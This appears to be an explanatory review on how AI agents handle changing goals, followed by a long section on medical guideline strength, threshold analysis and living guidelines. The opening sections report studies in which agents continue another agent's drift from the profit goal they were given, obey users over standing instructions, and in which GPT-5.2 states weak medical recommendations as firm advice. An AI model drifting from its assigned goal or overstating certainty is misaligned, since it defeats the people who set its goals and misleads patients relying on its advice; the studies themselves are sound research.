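Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With profit as the goal, none of them drifted noticeably over 30 quarters of pressure. The team then gave each new model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted towards low emissions, and let the new model trade for ten more quarters.

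All the models took over the same GPT-4o mini run, which had drifted from the right goal. Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off continued to drift. With reasoning on, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but pursued it imperfectly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. Because every model started from the same run, the results may depend partly on its details.

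Unclear instructions caused some of the trouble. GPT-5 mini didn't fully return to the profit goal under the original study's instructions, but it did when an added sentence specified that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Without that sentence, the instructions could seem to apply only to new money.

Old holdings remained a problem even with the clearer instructions. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini traded for 32 quarters with low emissions as a temporary goal, then for ten more quarters in which it should have pursued profit, before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within the next ten quarters. Most of the others recognised that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the low-emission stocks.

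A medical version of the experiment produced less inherited drift. Agents ordered an emergency room queue and were told to put insured patients before uninsured ones. The drift score was the share of possible ordering mistakes the agent made. With two insured and two uninsured patients, there are four possible mistakes, so putting one uninsured patient ahead of one insured patient scores 0.25. When newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini run under pressure, only Qwen3 235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues suggest that this task was simpler. A queue may also be easier to correct than a portfolio, because the agent can reorder it without selling anything.

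Low drift isn't clearly good in this case, because the score measures only how closely the agent kept to its goal, not whether it should have. The pressure to change course came from messages urging the agent to treat the sickest first and from critically ill patients, who had a 20 percent chance of dying at each step. An agent with a perfect score would have kept insured patients with minor complaints ahead of the critically ill.

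### Whose instructions prevail

A company's standing instructions usually override a user's, an ordering researchers call the *instruction hierarchy*. One might expect a model that follows this hierarchy well to resist drift too.

In one test, Menon and colleagues used the standing instructions to tell agents to maximise profit, then had the user tell them to minimise emissions. In a separate test, they rewrote the standing instructions after 15 quarters, changing the goal from profit to low emissions. This second change was legitimate because it was made in the standing instructions, where the goal is supposed to be set. The table combines these results with those from the first takeover experiment.

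| Model | After taking over the drifted run | When the standing goal changed | When a user contradicted the standing goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Switched | Always kept the standing goal |
| GPT-5 mini | Returned to the goal | Switched | Always kept the standing goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | Returned imperfectly | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | Continued the drift | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
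| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning on | Returned imperfectly | Switched | Did better than with reasoning off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | Drifted to some extent | Kept the old goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Qwen3 235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal | Did best after the two GPT models |

Following the instruction hierarchy was a poor predictor of resistance to drift. Qwen3 235B was among the better models at putting the standing goal above a user's instruction, but when it inherited another agent's history of trades, it continued that agent's drift. This is probably because the hierarchy ranks instructions, and a history of trades contains no competing instruction. The comparison covers only a few models, and the two GPT models did well on everything.

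Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off did nearly the opposite of what the hierarchy requires. It usually obeyed a user who had no authority to change the goal, but kept the old goal when the standing instructions changed. No new message announced that change, and the agent could still see 15 quarters of its own profit-seeking trades. It may have missed the new instructions or given the history more weight. A company that changes an agent's goal mid-task would be safer restarting the agent without the old history or checking its next few actions.

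### When the user announces a change

Users usually announce a change of goal. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 315 customer-service tasks in banking, air travel and retail in which simulated users switch goals, for example from unlocking a bank card to disputing a payment. The team counted the turns from each switch until the agent acknowledged the new goal, until it first used a relevant tool, and until it achieved the goal.

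The table gives results for the newly written tasks. An agent "recovered" if it acknowledged the new goal and didn't transfer the user to a human. The task score combines correct actions, communication and compliance with policy.

| Domain | Model | Goal changes recovered from (%) | Task score (out of 100) | Redundant tool calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 92.2 | 59.5 | 13.5 |
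| Airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2 | 69.9 | 24.1 |
| Airline | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6 | 40.0 | 14.5 |
| Retail | GPT-4o | 88.0 | 50.7 | 89.1 |
| Retail | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.5 | 79.6 | 65.4 |
| Retail | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5 | 51.3 | 66.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash often continued with its old plan for several turns after the user had moved on. But a model can acknowledge a change without acting on it well. In retail, GPT-4o recovered from far more changes than Gemini but had a slightly lower task score. Many of its retail calls repeated a lookup it had just made, although the measure of redundant calls also penalises more than two calls to the same function, which can be legitimate when a customer has several orders.

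These tests are fairly easy because users often stated the change explicitly, and the new goal was frequently an additional task rather than a replacement for the first. For example, an agent can dispute a payment without reversing anything it did to unlock the card.

### How quickly agents replan

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents during 165 web tasks, such as finding a route or managing an online shop. The user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. By default, the interruption came 60 percent of the way through the path the agent had taken on the original request.

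Most agents that succeeded did so quickly. After a requirement was added, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50 percent of the tasks within ten actions and 55 percent within thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 40 percent within ten actions and 44 percent within thirty. DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 reached only 23 to 30 percent after thirty actions. An agent that hadn't finished within about ten actions was therefore unlikely to finish. Failed runs also often used many more tokens than successful ones.

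Zou and colleagues compared these agents with ones that never received the update. When the user corrected a mistake, agents without the correction almost never succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.5 with the correction passed a 50 percent success rate within about 15 actions. This shows that agents used the corrections. Measuring how much they lost because the corrections came late requires a different comparison, with agents that had the full request from the start.

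In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on 30 tasks in which the user only added requirements. Across five models, 32 percent of results were better when the requirements arrived gradually, 28 percent were worse and 40 percent were the same. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse on average and GPT-6.1 Sol did better. Agents usually needed more actions when requirements were added gradually, but the quality of their results didn't consistently change. Low success rates in these benchmarks may therefore be mostly due to how hard the web tasks are.

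The full benchmark has 181 tasks. Some revisions replace an earlier requirement, while others do so only under a condition. For example, an overnight flight becomes acceptable only if daytime flights cost over $150 more. Each revision arrives when the agent reaches a certain stage of the task, such as seeing the first search results, because agents can be at different stages after completing the same percentage of a task.

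| Model | Tasks with every requirement met (%) | Average share of requirements met (%) | Suitable immediate response to a revision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.1 | 69.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.5 | 73.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 39.2 | 60.4 | 68.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.5 | 68.1 | 68.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.2 | 59.8 | 68.8 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also helped build the tasks, decided when to deliver the revisions and graded the results, so its narrow lead in the first column may not be real.

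The models were almost equally good at responding to a revision straight away, but a suitable immediate response only weakly predicted how many of the revision's requirements the agent would meet. For four of the five models, agents met only 2 to 5 percentage points more of the requirements when their immediate response had been suitable, while for GPT-6.1 Sol the gap was 12 points. The gap may be small because agents lose track of a revision later on, but errors by the judge would also shrink it. In one run, the agent correctly worked out that the user's condition now allowed a cheaper option, but then chose a more expensive one.

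Replacing a requirement wasn't consistently harder than adding one. On the simpler set of tasks, all five models met a smaller share of requirements when the user replaced one than when the user added one, and the difference was about 15 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. On the harder set, all five did slightly better with replacements. The tasks also differed, which may explain both results.

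### Work that the new goal makes obsolete

When its goal changes, an agent has to decide which of its earlier work is still valid. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who interrupts a coding agent and asks it to keep a program's existing interface and change only the code behind it. The agent should abandon its plan for a new interface, but what it has learned from reading the code is still useful.

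Agents sometimes acknowledge a change but keep a completed step that depends on the old goal. Zou and colleagues describe a case in which the user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university. The agent had already entered a starting point and calculated a route when the user gave a different starting point. In the unsuccessful run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey. A successful agent changed the form, recalculated and answered. A truth maintenance system would have withdrawn the old times automatically.

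One case can't show how common this mistake is, but IntentFlux, a benchmark introduced in *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), could help measure it. In the benchmark, users state requirements that they later replace or withdraw. The test includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade, so it can detect when an assistant ignores the withdrawal.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ways of handling a revision, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a subset of their tasks. When the agent simply continued, it met 64.7 percent of the requirements. Rewriting all the instructions so far as a single updated request raised this to 71.8 percent and reduced the average number of actions from 50 to 45. Resetting the browser lowered the share of requirements met to 58.6 percent, because the agent had to repeat work and sometimes ran out of steps.

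Clearing the conversation while keeping the browser open made almost no difference on its own, and it reduced the benefit of the rewritten request from 71.8 to 66.3 percent. In the experiments by Laban and Hayashi, by contrast, GPT-4o did best when it received all the facts in a new conversation. An agent's history records its progress as well as outdated assumptions, so clearing it removes both. On this evidence, the best approach when a user revises a request is to restate the whole goal and let the agent continue from where it is.

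### Following a change of mind across sessions

Some assistants remember users for months, and users' opinions and priorities change in that time. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) used 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 conversations each, about health, politics, personal values and products. After each conversation, a model had to estimate the user's current views, such as how much the user trusted vaccines, on a scale from −1 to 1. Human annotators supplied the correct answers.

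In some conversations, new evidence changed the user's view. In others, there was no new evidence and the view should have stayed the same. The *Evidence Sensitivity Index* separates a model's response to the two:

share of conversations with new evidence in which the model's estimate changed − share of conversations without new evidence in which it changed.

A change counts if it is larger than 0.15. If a model changes its estimate in 70 percent of the conversations with evidence and 20 percent of those without, its index is 0.50, the difference between the two rates. A model that always or never changes its estimate scores zero. The index doesn't reflect whether the estimate moved in the right direction, so the study measures accuracy after new evidence separately.

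| Model, with access to earlier conversations | Evidence Sensitivity Index | Accuracy after new evidence (maximum 1) | Resistance to drift (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Mistral Large | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
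| Llama 3 8B | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Across the seven models in Myakala and colleagues' results, those that are better at following real changes also tend to be better at resisting drift, and Llama 3 8B is worst at both. The paper concludes the opposite, that models which follow real changes well are worse at resisting drift. That is true of the top three models, all now old, but not of the full set.

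The drift score has a more serious problem. Its formula compares the direction of the model's change with the direction of the user's. If the user's view hasn't changed, the formula gives a perfect score whatever the model does. The reported differences must therefore come from conversations in which the annotators recorded a change in the user's view, even though there was no new evidence. The Evidence Sensitivity Index doesn't have this flaw and is the more useful measure.

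Neither score measures whether an assistant pushes users towards new opinions, although the study partly interprets its results that way. The histories were written in advance, so the models' responses could not influence the user. The models also estimated the user's views without giving advice, and a model could detect a change of mind and still repeat its old recommendation.

The distinction between evidence-driven change and drift also suits beliefs better than objectives. If a user trusts a vaccine more after a new trial, the trial explains the change. But a user who decides to value time with her family over a promotion may have no new evidence to offer, and an assistant giving career advice should still follow her decision. It only needs to be sure the decision is hers, and it can ask her when an old conversation conflicts with a new one.

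## How much must evidence change before a medical recommendation should change?

When a patient's priorities change or a new trial is published, the patient and her doctor need to know whether the change is big enough to alter the advice. Guideline panels have to consider both kinds of change in advance, because they write one recommendation for thousands of patients whose priorities differ and base it on trials that later trials may contradict. Many panels therefore rate the strength of each recommendation. Some statisticians also calculate how much the evidence would have to change before a different treatment became the best option.

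### How the GRADE system produces a recommendation

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the best-known system for setting the strength of a medical recommendation. More than 100 organisations, including the WHO, have adopted it, according to a 2026 editorial in the *United European Gastroenterology Journal*.

A panel first rates its certainty in the evidence on each important outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, as Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016) explain in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*. The panel then lowers the rating if, for example, the trials had design flaws, gave imprecise or conflicting results, or studied patients unlike those the recommendation is for.

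Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, describe how to get from these ratings to a recommendation. The panel begins with evidence about what patients value and uses it to choose the smallest difference in each outcome that patients would consider important. It then weighs the benefits against the harms and burdens, taking into account how certain the evidence is and how patients value the outcomes. Cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary and matter most when the panel is advising a health system rather than an individual. The panel makes a strong recommendation if the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional (or weak) one if the balance is less clear.

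Suppose a drug prevents 20 strokes and causes 10 serious bleeds for every 1,000 people who take it. The drug is worth taking for anyone who considers a bleed less than twice as bad as a stroke. If nearly all patients fear strokes more than bleeds, and the trials were good, the panel can recommend the drug strongly. If the drug caused 18 bleeds instead, patients who consider a bleed more than about 1.1 times as bad as a stroke should decline it. The panel might still recommend the drug, but only conditionally, because patients' values would now lie on both sides of the treat-or-wait threshold.

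Low certainty has a similar effect. Suppose the drug still causes 10 bleeds, but the trials were poor and it may prevent from 5 to 35 strokes. The break-even point is then between 0.5 and 3.5, so even some patients who fear strokes more than bleeds might be better off without the drug. Guyatt and colleagues therefore reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, with few exceptions. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline authors, lists five exceptions. In all of them, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. One exception applies when a treatment might save lives in a life-threatening situation.

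The *European Society for Organ Transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment of chronic lung allograft dysfunction* defines the two labels by what informed people would choose. All or almost all would follow a strong recommendation. Most would follow a conditional one, but a substantial number would not. Readers of a conditional recommendation therefore know in advance that a patient with other values could justifiably decline the treatment after thinking it over. Guyatt and colleagues also want panels to write down the values behind each recommendation. If a panel notes that it put more weight on avoiding strokes than on avoiding bleeds, a patient who disagrees can see that the advice may not suit her.

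However, a panel can use the same label for two different reasons. The benefits and harms may be close, in which case the patient's own view could change the advice today, or the certainty may be low, in which case a new trial could change it next year. A panel that calls its certainty "moderate" also hasn't said how far the estimate could fall before its recommendation would be wrong.

### How far one trial's result could move

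Caldwell and colleagues use *threshold analysis* to find how large a bias in one piece of evidence must be to change a recommendation, and what the new recommendation would be.

In the simplest case, three trials compare a new drug with an old one. The difference in each trial is the new drug's average advantage on some scale, with positive numbers favouring the new drug. Larger trials get more weight, so that the pooled difference is

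0.50 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.22.

The panel recommends the new drug because the pooled difference, 0.22, is above zero. The pooled difference would fall to zero if the first trial's result fell by 0.22 / 0.50 = 0.44, from 0.30 to −0.14. The same calculation for the other trials gives the last two columns of the table. The confidence intervals assume that each trial's weight reflects its precision.

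| Trial | Weight (%) | Difference | 95 percent confidence interval | Fall needed to change the advice | Result at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.58 | 0.44 | −0.14 |
| Second | 30 | 0.10 | −0.26 to 0.46 | 0.73 | −0.63 |
| Third | 20 | 0.20 | −0.24 to 0.64 | 1.10 | −0.90 |

A confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that fit a trial's result, allowing for chance. The lower end of the first trial's interval is 0.02, well above −0.14, so chance alone is unlikely to have produced an error large enough to change the advice. The margin is even wider for the other two trials. The second trial on its own gives little reason to prefer the new drug, since its interval includes zero, but the recommendation does not depend much on that trial.

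A confidence interval allows only for chance, not for bias. If the patients in the first trial knew which drug they were taking, for instance, their reports of feeling better could exaggerate the benefit by more than the interval suggests. Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, warn that this can happen even in large trials with precise results. The panel would have to judge whether a bias of 0.44 is believable. If it is not, it can keep its recommendation despite doubts about the trial.

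If the journal retracted the first trial altogether, rather than finding that its result was too high, the other two would pool to 0.14. The new drug would still be ahead, but the confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.42, so a panel that had strongly recommended the drug would probably have to make its recommendation conditional.

### From two treatments to a network

Doctors usually have more than two options, and few trials compare all of them. *Network meta-analysis* combines trials that each compare only some of the treatments. If one trial compares A with B and another compares B with C, together they give an indirect estimate of how A compares with C. A trial can therefore affect the estimates for treatments it didn't test.

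Phillippo and colleagues generalise the calculation above. For each trial and each rival treatment, the change in the trial's result that would bring the rival level with the best treatment is

−(the best treatment's lead over the rival) / (the trial's influence on that lead).

The influence is how much the lead changes when the trial's result rises by one unit. In the three-trial example, the lead is 0.22 and the first trial's influence is 0.50, so the trial's result would again have to change by −0.44 to erase the lead. In a network, the analyst repeats the calculation for every rival and keeps the smallest change in each direction. The trial's result can move between these two limits without altering the recommendation, and the rival that sets each limit is the treatment that would take over beyond it. There may be no limit in one direction. In the example, raising the first trial's result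 would never favour the old drug.

Caldwell and colleagues applied an earlier version of the method to a network of 25 trials of weight-loss programmes. They shifted the pooled estimate for each pair of diets in small steps and checked which diet was best after each step. Before any shift, low-fat diets were best, with an average loss of 7.88 kg after 12 months compared with no diet, and low-carbohydrate diets were close behind at 7.49 kg. The table gives five of the ten comparisons. "Moderate" diets have a moderate balance of nutrients, and LEARN is a programme that combines diet with exercise and changes in attitude.

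| Comparison | First diet's observed advantage (kg) | Change that would alter the recommendation (kg) | New best option | GRADE rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fat and low-carbohydrate | 0.33 | −0.9 | Low-carbohydrate | Moderate |
| Low-fat and moderate | 1.84 | −0.9 | Low-carbohydrate | Moderate |
| Low-carbohydrate and moderate | 1.07 | +1.0 | Low-carbohydrate | Moderate |
| Low-carbohydrate and LEARN | 1.23 | −4.5 | LEARN | Low |
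| Low-carbohydrate and no diet | 9.34 | None within 5 either way | – | Moderate |

The comparison in the last row has by far the largest effect and comes from a single trial, but changing it hardly affects the choice between the two leading diets, which depends on the difference between their estimates. If low-carbohydrate diets turned out to work better against no diet, the estimate for low-fat diets would rise almost as much, because other trials closely link the two estimates.

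All three comparisons that a bias of about 1 kg could overturn had moderate GRADE ratings, and none of the four with low ratings was that sensitive. In a second network, of drugs to prevent hip fractures, the only comparison with a high rating was among the six that a fairly large bias could overturn. Two networks are too few to show that ratings and sensitivity are generally unrelated, but there is no reason to expect them to match, because a GRADE rating reflects how likely an estimate is to be wrong, while a threshold measures how wrong it would have to be to change the recommendation. A panel needs to worry most about estimates that have low ratings and that a small bias could overturn.

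In *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence* (2019), Phillippo and colleagues later proposed replacing GRADE with the method in guidelines based on network meta-analyses. The method seems better as an addition to GRADE, because a threshold of 0.44 is reassuring only if you have also checked the trial for flaws.

The same recommendation can also be robust for one purpose and fragile for another. In *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations*, Wells, Bujkiewicz and Hubbard (2022) examined ways to get families with young children to make their homes safer. A package of education, free or cheap equipment, fitting and a home inspection ranked first for installing stair gates and for storing dangerous household products safely. The stair-gate result was robust because no plausible change in any of the 12 studies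 would have put another option first.

The safe-storage result depended heavily on one trial, which compared the full package with one that left out the fitting. About 57 percent of families stored products safely with the full package and 56 percent without the fitting, so a change of one percentage point would erase the full package's advantage. A family would lose almost nothing from the wrong choice, but a council that had to pay for the fitting would want to know how close the two packages were.

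A recommendation can be "robust" even when little evidence supports it. Only one of the 12 stair-gate studies tested the full package. In that study, 90 percent of the families who received the package had a gate, compared with 53 percent of those who did not. Chance could not plausibly account for an advantage this large, but a serious flaw in the study might.

### Objections to threshold analysis

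Threshold analysis works only if the panel has a definite rule for choosing the best treatment, and the same evidence can make a recommendation fragile under one rule and very secure under another. In the three-trial example, the rule was to choose the drug with the better average result. Suppose instead that the new drug has unpleasant side effects, so the panel would recommend it only if its advantage was at least 0.15. The first trial's result would then have to fall by only 0.14 to change the recommendation, to 0.16, which is well inside its confidence interval. If the new drug was already standard and the panel would abandon it only if the old drug was better by 0.15, the result would have to fall by 0.74.

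Phillippo and colleagues reply that the method can accommodate other rules. An analyst can require a minimum important difference, as in this example, or replace the treatment's effect with a measure of net benefit that includes side effects and costs, though rules in which the net benefit is not proportional to the effect need further work. This answers the technical problem but leaves the panel to decide which rules are reasonable. A panel could run the analysis under several rules. If the recommendation stayed the same under all of them, the panel would have a good reason to call it strong. If it changed under rules that many patients would accept, it should be conditional.

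A related complaint is that the method puts too much emphasis on finding a single best treatment. The NHS's *GRADE approach to drawing conclusions from a network meta-analysis*, a summary of a BMJ article, notes that these analyses rarely show that one treatment is better than all the others. The article instead groups treatments by whether their effects are trivial, small, moderate or large. Such grouping is appealing in the weight-loss case, where the leading diet was ahead by only 0.39 kg.

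But threshold analysis can also show that the leading options are nearly equal. Phillippo and colleagues applied it to six clot-dissolving treatments and found that changing the log-odds of death in one trial by just 0.01 would make a different treatment rank best. They concluded that, leaving aside costs and side effects, a panel would probably recommend any of three treatments. Caldwell and colleagues similarly suggest recommending a low-fat diet, but telling patients who don't want one that they can choose a low-carbohydrate diet with confidence.

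The method also leaves people to make the hardest judgement, which is whether a bias as large as the threshold, such as 0.9 kg, is likely. Caldwell and colleagues chose 1 kg as the largest plausible bias for the diets and 0.5 on the log-odds scale for the fracture drugs, but other experts could choose differently. Caldwell's team responds that earlier research on how much flawed trials exaggerate their results can guide the choice. For outcomes that doctors can check objectively, such as a broken hip, those exaggerations have been well below 0.5. Teriparatide would replace risedronate as the recommended fracture drug if one estimate was wrong by 0.3, but the team considers even that error larger than earlier research would suggest.

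Threshold analysis can at least reduce the number of judgements a panel must make about bias. Phillippo and colleagues examined a network of 41 treatments for social anxiety, with 100 studies and 84 direct comparisons. Only five comparisons could change the recommendation if their estimates shifted by less than 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect in psychology. A panel short of time could check those five for bias first.

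The basic method changes one result at a time, which is a limitation because trials often share a flaw. If all three trials in the example exaggerated the benefit equally, the recommendation would change once each result fell by only 0.22, half the threshold for the first trial alone. Analysts can test the effect of a shared flaw by adding up the influences of the trials they suspect. In the social anxiety network, the combination of group therapy and the drug phenelzine remained the recommendation unless every drug treatment was less effective than estimated by 0.67 standard deviations, more than one would expect from a shared bias. But analysts can only test for a flaw they have thought of, and the results become difficult to display or interpret when several biases vary independently.

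### Does GPT-5 preserve the strength of a recommendation?

If an assistant passes on a guideline panel's advice without saying how strongly the panel recommended it, the user loses that information. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*. They took all 59 statements, 44 strong recommendations and 15 weak, from four European bowel guidelines on topics such as removing polyps and monitoring patients after cancer surgery. They wrote a short case for each statement and, in December 2025, asked GPT-5.2 for the most appropriate management according to current guidelines.

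Three specialists judged whether each answer agreed with the guideline and whether its wording matched the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. An answer that said a patient "should" have a procedure would fail the second test if the guideline only weakly recommended it.

| Statements | Agreed with the guideline (%) | Wording suited the strength and evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
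| All 59 | 91.5 | 74.6 |
| Strong recommendations | 90.9 | 86.4 |
| Weak recommendations | 93.3 | 33.3 |
| High- or moderate-quality evidence | 92.7 | 90.2 |
| Low-quality evidence | 88.9 | 44.4 |

GPT-5.2 gave the right advice about equally often for strong and weak recommendations, but it worded only 5 of the 15 weak ones appropriately. Maida and colleagues call this *certainty inflation*. The overall score of 74.6 percent understates the problem. Because 44 of the 59 recommendations were strong, a model that worded everything as strong advice would get the same score if only strength were graded.

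The team then repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to consider the strength of each recommendation and the evidence behind it, and to adjust its wording to match. Appropriate wording rose from 44 to 56 of the 59 answers. With only three failures, the model must have worded at least 41 of the 44 strong recommendations and 12 of the 15 weak ones appropriately, so it can't simply have hedged every answer. GPT-5.2 could evidently tell most strong recommendations from weak ones but did not convey the difference unless asked. Johnson and Gaissmaier found a similar gap between GPT-5.5's stored knowledge and its advice on preventive care.

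The study is small, and the specialists knew each recommendation's strength when they judged the wording. This could have influenced them, although they agreed closely with one another. The team collected only one answer per prompt, and the second prompt described almost exactly what the specialists would look for. The published counts of appropriately worded answers should total 44, but they add up to 43 when divided by strength and 45 when divided by quality of evidence. These problems don't seem enough to explain the wide gap between 86 and 33 percent, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

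Losing the label matters because it is often a patient's only indication of how easily the advice could change. A panel would conditionally suggest the drug that prevents 20 strokes and causes 18 bleeds, and a patient who reads "we suggest" may ask what the alternative is. If her assistant tells her she should take the drug, she has no reason to mention that she fears bleeding more than a stroke, even though this would reverse the advice. She then gets a recommendation that is correct for most people but not for her, and a test that measured only agreement with the guideline would count it as a success.

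Without the label, a later revision will also look to her as if the panel had blundered. If the original advice was conditional because the evidence was poor, the panel had allowed for a new trial reversing it. Someone who heard only "you should" wouldn't know that, and she may trust the new advice less as a result.

Hedging every answer would hide the difference too, so an assistant should state how strong the recommendation is and why. For this drug, it could explain that most people would take it, but that anyone who considers a serious bleed clearly worse than a stroke should not. If the advice was conditional because the trials were poor, the assistant should say so, since the patient's priorities would not resolve that uncertainty.

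## When do guideline makers revise a recommendation?

Even when a panel expects that new evidence could overturn its advice, someone has to notice that evidence and decide whether it matters. Reviewing a whole guideline can take years, so guideline makers need a way to decide which developments justify a review.

### New facts and new objectives

*Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle, Woolf and colleagues, 2012) lists six situations that might require an update. The table sorts them into changes of fact and changes of objective, with invented examples about the drug that prevents 20 strokes and causes 10 serious bleeds per 1,000 patients.

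| What changes | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on benefits and harms | Fact | A new trial finds 18 bleeds, not 10 |
| Available treatments | Fact | A new drug prevents as many strokes with fewer bleeds |
| Evidence that current practice is already optimal | Fact | Nearly all suitable patients now get the drug, so doctors no longer need the advice |
| Outcomes considered important | Objective | The panel starts to count the burden of regular blood tests |
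| Values placed on outcomes | Objective | Patients come to fear bleeds more than strokes |
| Resources for health care | Objective | A smaller budget makes the panel less willing to pay for each stroke prevented |

The division between facts and objectives isn't perfect. A budget cut is a fact, but it acts like a change of objective because it alters the trade-off the panel must make.

Guideline makers have focused mostly on detecting new facts. According to Shekelle and colleagues, nobody had systematically studied how the values people place on outcomes change over time, and a general policy on resources is unlikely to help because health systems judge affordability differently. NICE, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, also uses mainly factual triggers. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, give as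 examples a relevant new study, a change in policy or law, a drug withdrawal or safety warning, and data showing that a disease has become more or less dangerous. None of these would necessarily alert the panel to a gradual shift in patients' priorities.

### When the advice changes but the evidence does not

Recommendations can change for reasons other than new evidence, as happened in a Dutch guideline on minimally invasive surgery, in which surgeons operate through small openings. Tummers, Coppus and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency based updating of evidence based surgical guidelines*, compared the guideline's 2011 version with the 2021 version, which they had helped write. They separated each conclusion about the evidence from the recommendation about what to do.

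They report that the recommendations on six questions changed although the conclusions did not. On three more questions, the panel changed its recommendation because there were more studies, although these did not alter the conclusion either. Both changed on only two questions, and neither changed on another two. (These categories add up to 13, but the update covered only 12 of the old recommendations. The detailed list seems to support five changes of the first kind, not six.)

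For example, in 2011 the panel preferred an "open" technique for entering the abdomen of a pregnant patient, in which the surgeon cuts through the abdominal wall instead of puncturing it. In 2021 it told surgeons to use whichever technique they knew best and to adjust the entry point to the height of the uterus. Formal evidence was still scarce, but by then surgeons had used all the techniques in pregnant patients, apparently safely. That experience is a kind of new fact, so the change may well have been warranted.

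Other changes are harder to attribute to new facts. The 2011 panel suggested that surgeons consider stitching through the full thickness of the abdominal wall to reduce the risk of hernias. The 2021 panel dropped this advice because it considered the evidence insufficient. The evidence had been weak in 2011 too, so the panel seems to have raised its standard for making a recommendation. Tummers and colleagues explain that surgeons had needed guidance when the techniques were new, even if it rested mostly on the panel's authority. Only one person sat on both panels, so the new members may also have judged the same evidence differently.

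Comparing evidence ratings would not have revealed any of this, because the panel switched to GRADE between versions. The evidence on how to enter the abdomen had the top rating on the old Dutch scale and "very low" on GRADE, although the conclusion was the same. An assistant that compared only the ratings could wrongly infer that later studies had discredited the earlier ones.

Guideline makers could prevent such mistakes by explaining each change, but they often don't. In *Updated recommendations*, Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues (2014) examined nine updated NICE guidelines in which 296 recommendations had been replaced, amended or deleted. The guidelines explained only 81 of these changes. For the rest, neither a doctor nor an assistant could easily tell whether NICE had new facts or new priorities, or had merely reworded the advice.

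### How a living guideline works

A *living guideline* is one whose makers search for evidence continually and revise a recommendation when a set trigger is met. *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?*, an evaluation of Australia's stroke guidelines, reports that this approach differs from the conventional one in that the makers check for new studies frequently, often every month, and can revise one recommendation without reopening the whole guideline.

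Australia's National COVID-19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce ran one of the fastest living guidelines. Its process had six main steps:

1. **Choose the questions.** Panels of clinicians gave priority to questions that affected many patients or had a large effect on their health, and to those where practice varied, the evidence was uncertain or new studies were likely.
2. **Search.** Every day, an information specialist checked research databases, leading medical journals and preprint servers, which publish papers before peer review. The specialist also looked for retractions.
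3. **Appraise.** The evidence team extracted the results of relevant studies and rated their certainty using GRADE.
4. **Apply the trigger.** The team checked whether the evidence met criteria agreed in advance. If it was too weak to support a useful recommendation, the study went on a watch list.
5. **Decide.** The relevant panel drew up or revised the recommendation, with advice from a separate panel on patients' values. A leadership group and a steering committee then had to approve it.
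6. **Publish.** The Taskforce released a new version with a number and a date.

McDonald and Turner (2024), in *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance*, report that the first version of the guideline appeared on 3 April 2020 with nine recommendations, all based on expert consensus. The 74th version appeared in May 2023 with over 200. Updates could follow new evidence very quickly. On 15 July 2020, researchers from RECOVERY, a large British trial, released a preprint on the drug hydroxychloroquine. The version published the next day drew attention to the results, although the panel had not yet formally included them in a recommendation.

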